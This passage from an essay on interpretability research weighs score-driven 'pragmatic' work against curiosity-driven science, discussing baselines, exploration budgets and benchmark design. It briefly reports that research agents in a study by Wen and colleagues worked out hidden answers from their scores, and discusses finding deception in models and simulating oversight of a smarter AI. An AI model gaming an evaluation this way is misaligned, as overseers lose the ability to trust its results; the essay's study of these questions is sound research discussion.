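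Another criticism is that pursuing scores leaves less room for understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and the pragmatic approach compares the results with baselines that don't require it. Over time, projects continue if they raise a score, whether or not anyone learns anything from them. A method can also become popular because it is useful, even while its explanations remain doubtful. For example, some recent tools use one language model to describe another's activations in words, and the description can include thoughts that the activations don't contain.

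Nanda and his colleagues reply in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a task can test understanding itself, because correctly predicting a model's behavior counts as success even if no safety score improves. This answers much of the criticism, but a finding that doesn't yet lead to a testable prediction would still lose support.

How much that matters depends on whether partial understanding is enough. Some people hoped that SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety," a complete and accurate list of what a model computes, which they could check for anything dangerous. Accepting partial explanations means giving up on this. Marks doubts that a complete account would be much more useful than a rough one. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

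Wiblin pointed out that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda argues that no area of safety research can offer certainty, and that finding deception with medium reliability would still be very helpful.

The most far-reaching criticism is that major discoveries cannot be justified in advance by their uses. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had worked only on problems likely to produce useful results within ten years, they might have chosen different ones. These critics think a field organized around near-term tasks will miss the kind of insight that could solve its hardest problems.

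In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues say that this might be true, and that some of the field should keep doing basic science out of curiosity, though their team disagrees about how much. They argue that researchers already do more basic science than its value justifies because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher would probably do more good working on practical problems. They also see a problem with appealing to great discoveries, since it is easier to persist with a great idea than to know which ideas are great, and many people have spent months on ideas that led nowhere.

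Others defend incremental work more strongly, arguing that most progress has come from small improvements and that many partial safeguards could greatly reduce the risk even if nobody finds a complete solution. Examples like Newton and Darwin don't prove that open-ended projects work better, because people remember the ones that succeeded and forget the ones that failed.

Lindsey's team works somewhere between these positions. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team picks an interesting behavior, follows its curiosity until it understands the behavior, and often tests the result on a practical task at the end. Lindsey finds tasks useful for that final check but not especially helpful along the way. Nanda and his colleagues consider the team unusually successful, but they attribute its success to good judgment about what to study and a choice of problems that few others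 had examined, advantages they don't expect most researchers to have.

Research agents may not have them either. Chen and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on the approach that dominated published research, which is almost the opposite of choosing neglected problems.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to reserve some effort for exploration. In the AxBench example with five steering methods, an agent that always chose prompting would average 0.894. If it chose at random among the five methods a tenth of the time, its average would fall by 4%, to about 0.856, but it would try the SAE once in every 50 choices instead of almost never.

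Trying a poor method again takes little effort, but it doesn't improve the method. Wu and colleagues spent months turning a weak steering vector into a good one, with no guarantee of success. An agent would need long stretches of protected time for such work, and its funders would have to accept that much of that time will produce nothing. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration reduces the waste, but the team admits in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that some research, such as developing new network designs, needs longer.

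Another remedy is to work on tasks where baselines fail. Rajamanoharan advises researchers to try strong baselines on every new project, and to get excited only when interpretability helps with a problem those baselines don't solve. This would direct effort to the problems where understanding is most likely to help.

Much of the effort comes before the research starts, because someone has to tune the baselines properly to find out whether they fail. For example, a researcher who relied on AxBench's original scores would have underestimated LoRA, which did much better when it was later tuned well. Tasks can also stop qualifying as models improve, since a prompt that fails on one model may work on the next. Some of the remaining tasks will be ones that no method can solve yet.

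Researchers can also make a task harder for baselines by withholding information. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests imitating the problem of overseeing an AI smarter than people by having researchers investigate a current model without looking at its outputs, which they can show only to a weaker model. Similarly, someone could build a dataset in which two explanations agree on every training example, and keep the examples where they differ hidden for use only in scoring.

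This makes it possible to score the kind of problem Marks cares about. But the designer has to have the hidden examples, so every such task is one where somebody could get the data. Success would show that a method can work without those examples, but not that real problems of this kind are common. To enforce the restrictions, the designer would also have to limit how often agents can submit their work, because Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden answers from their scores.
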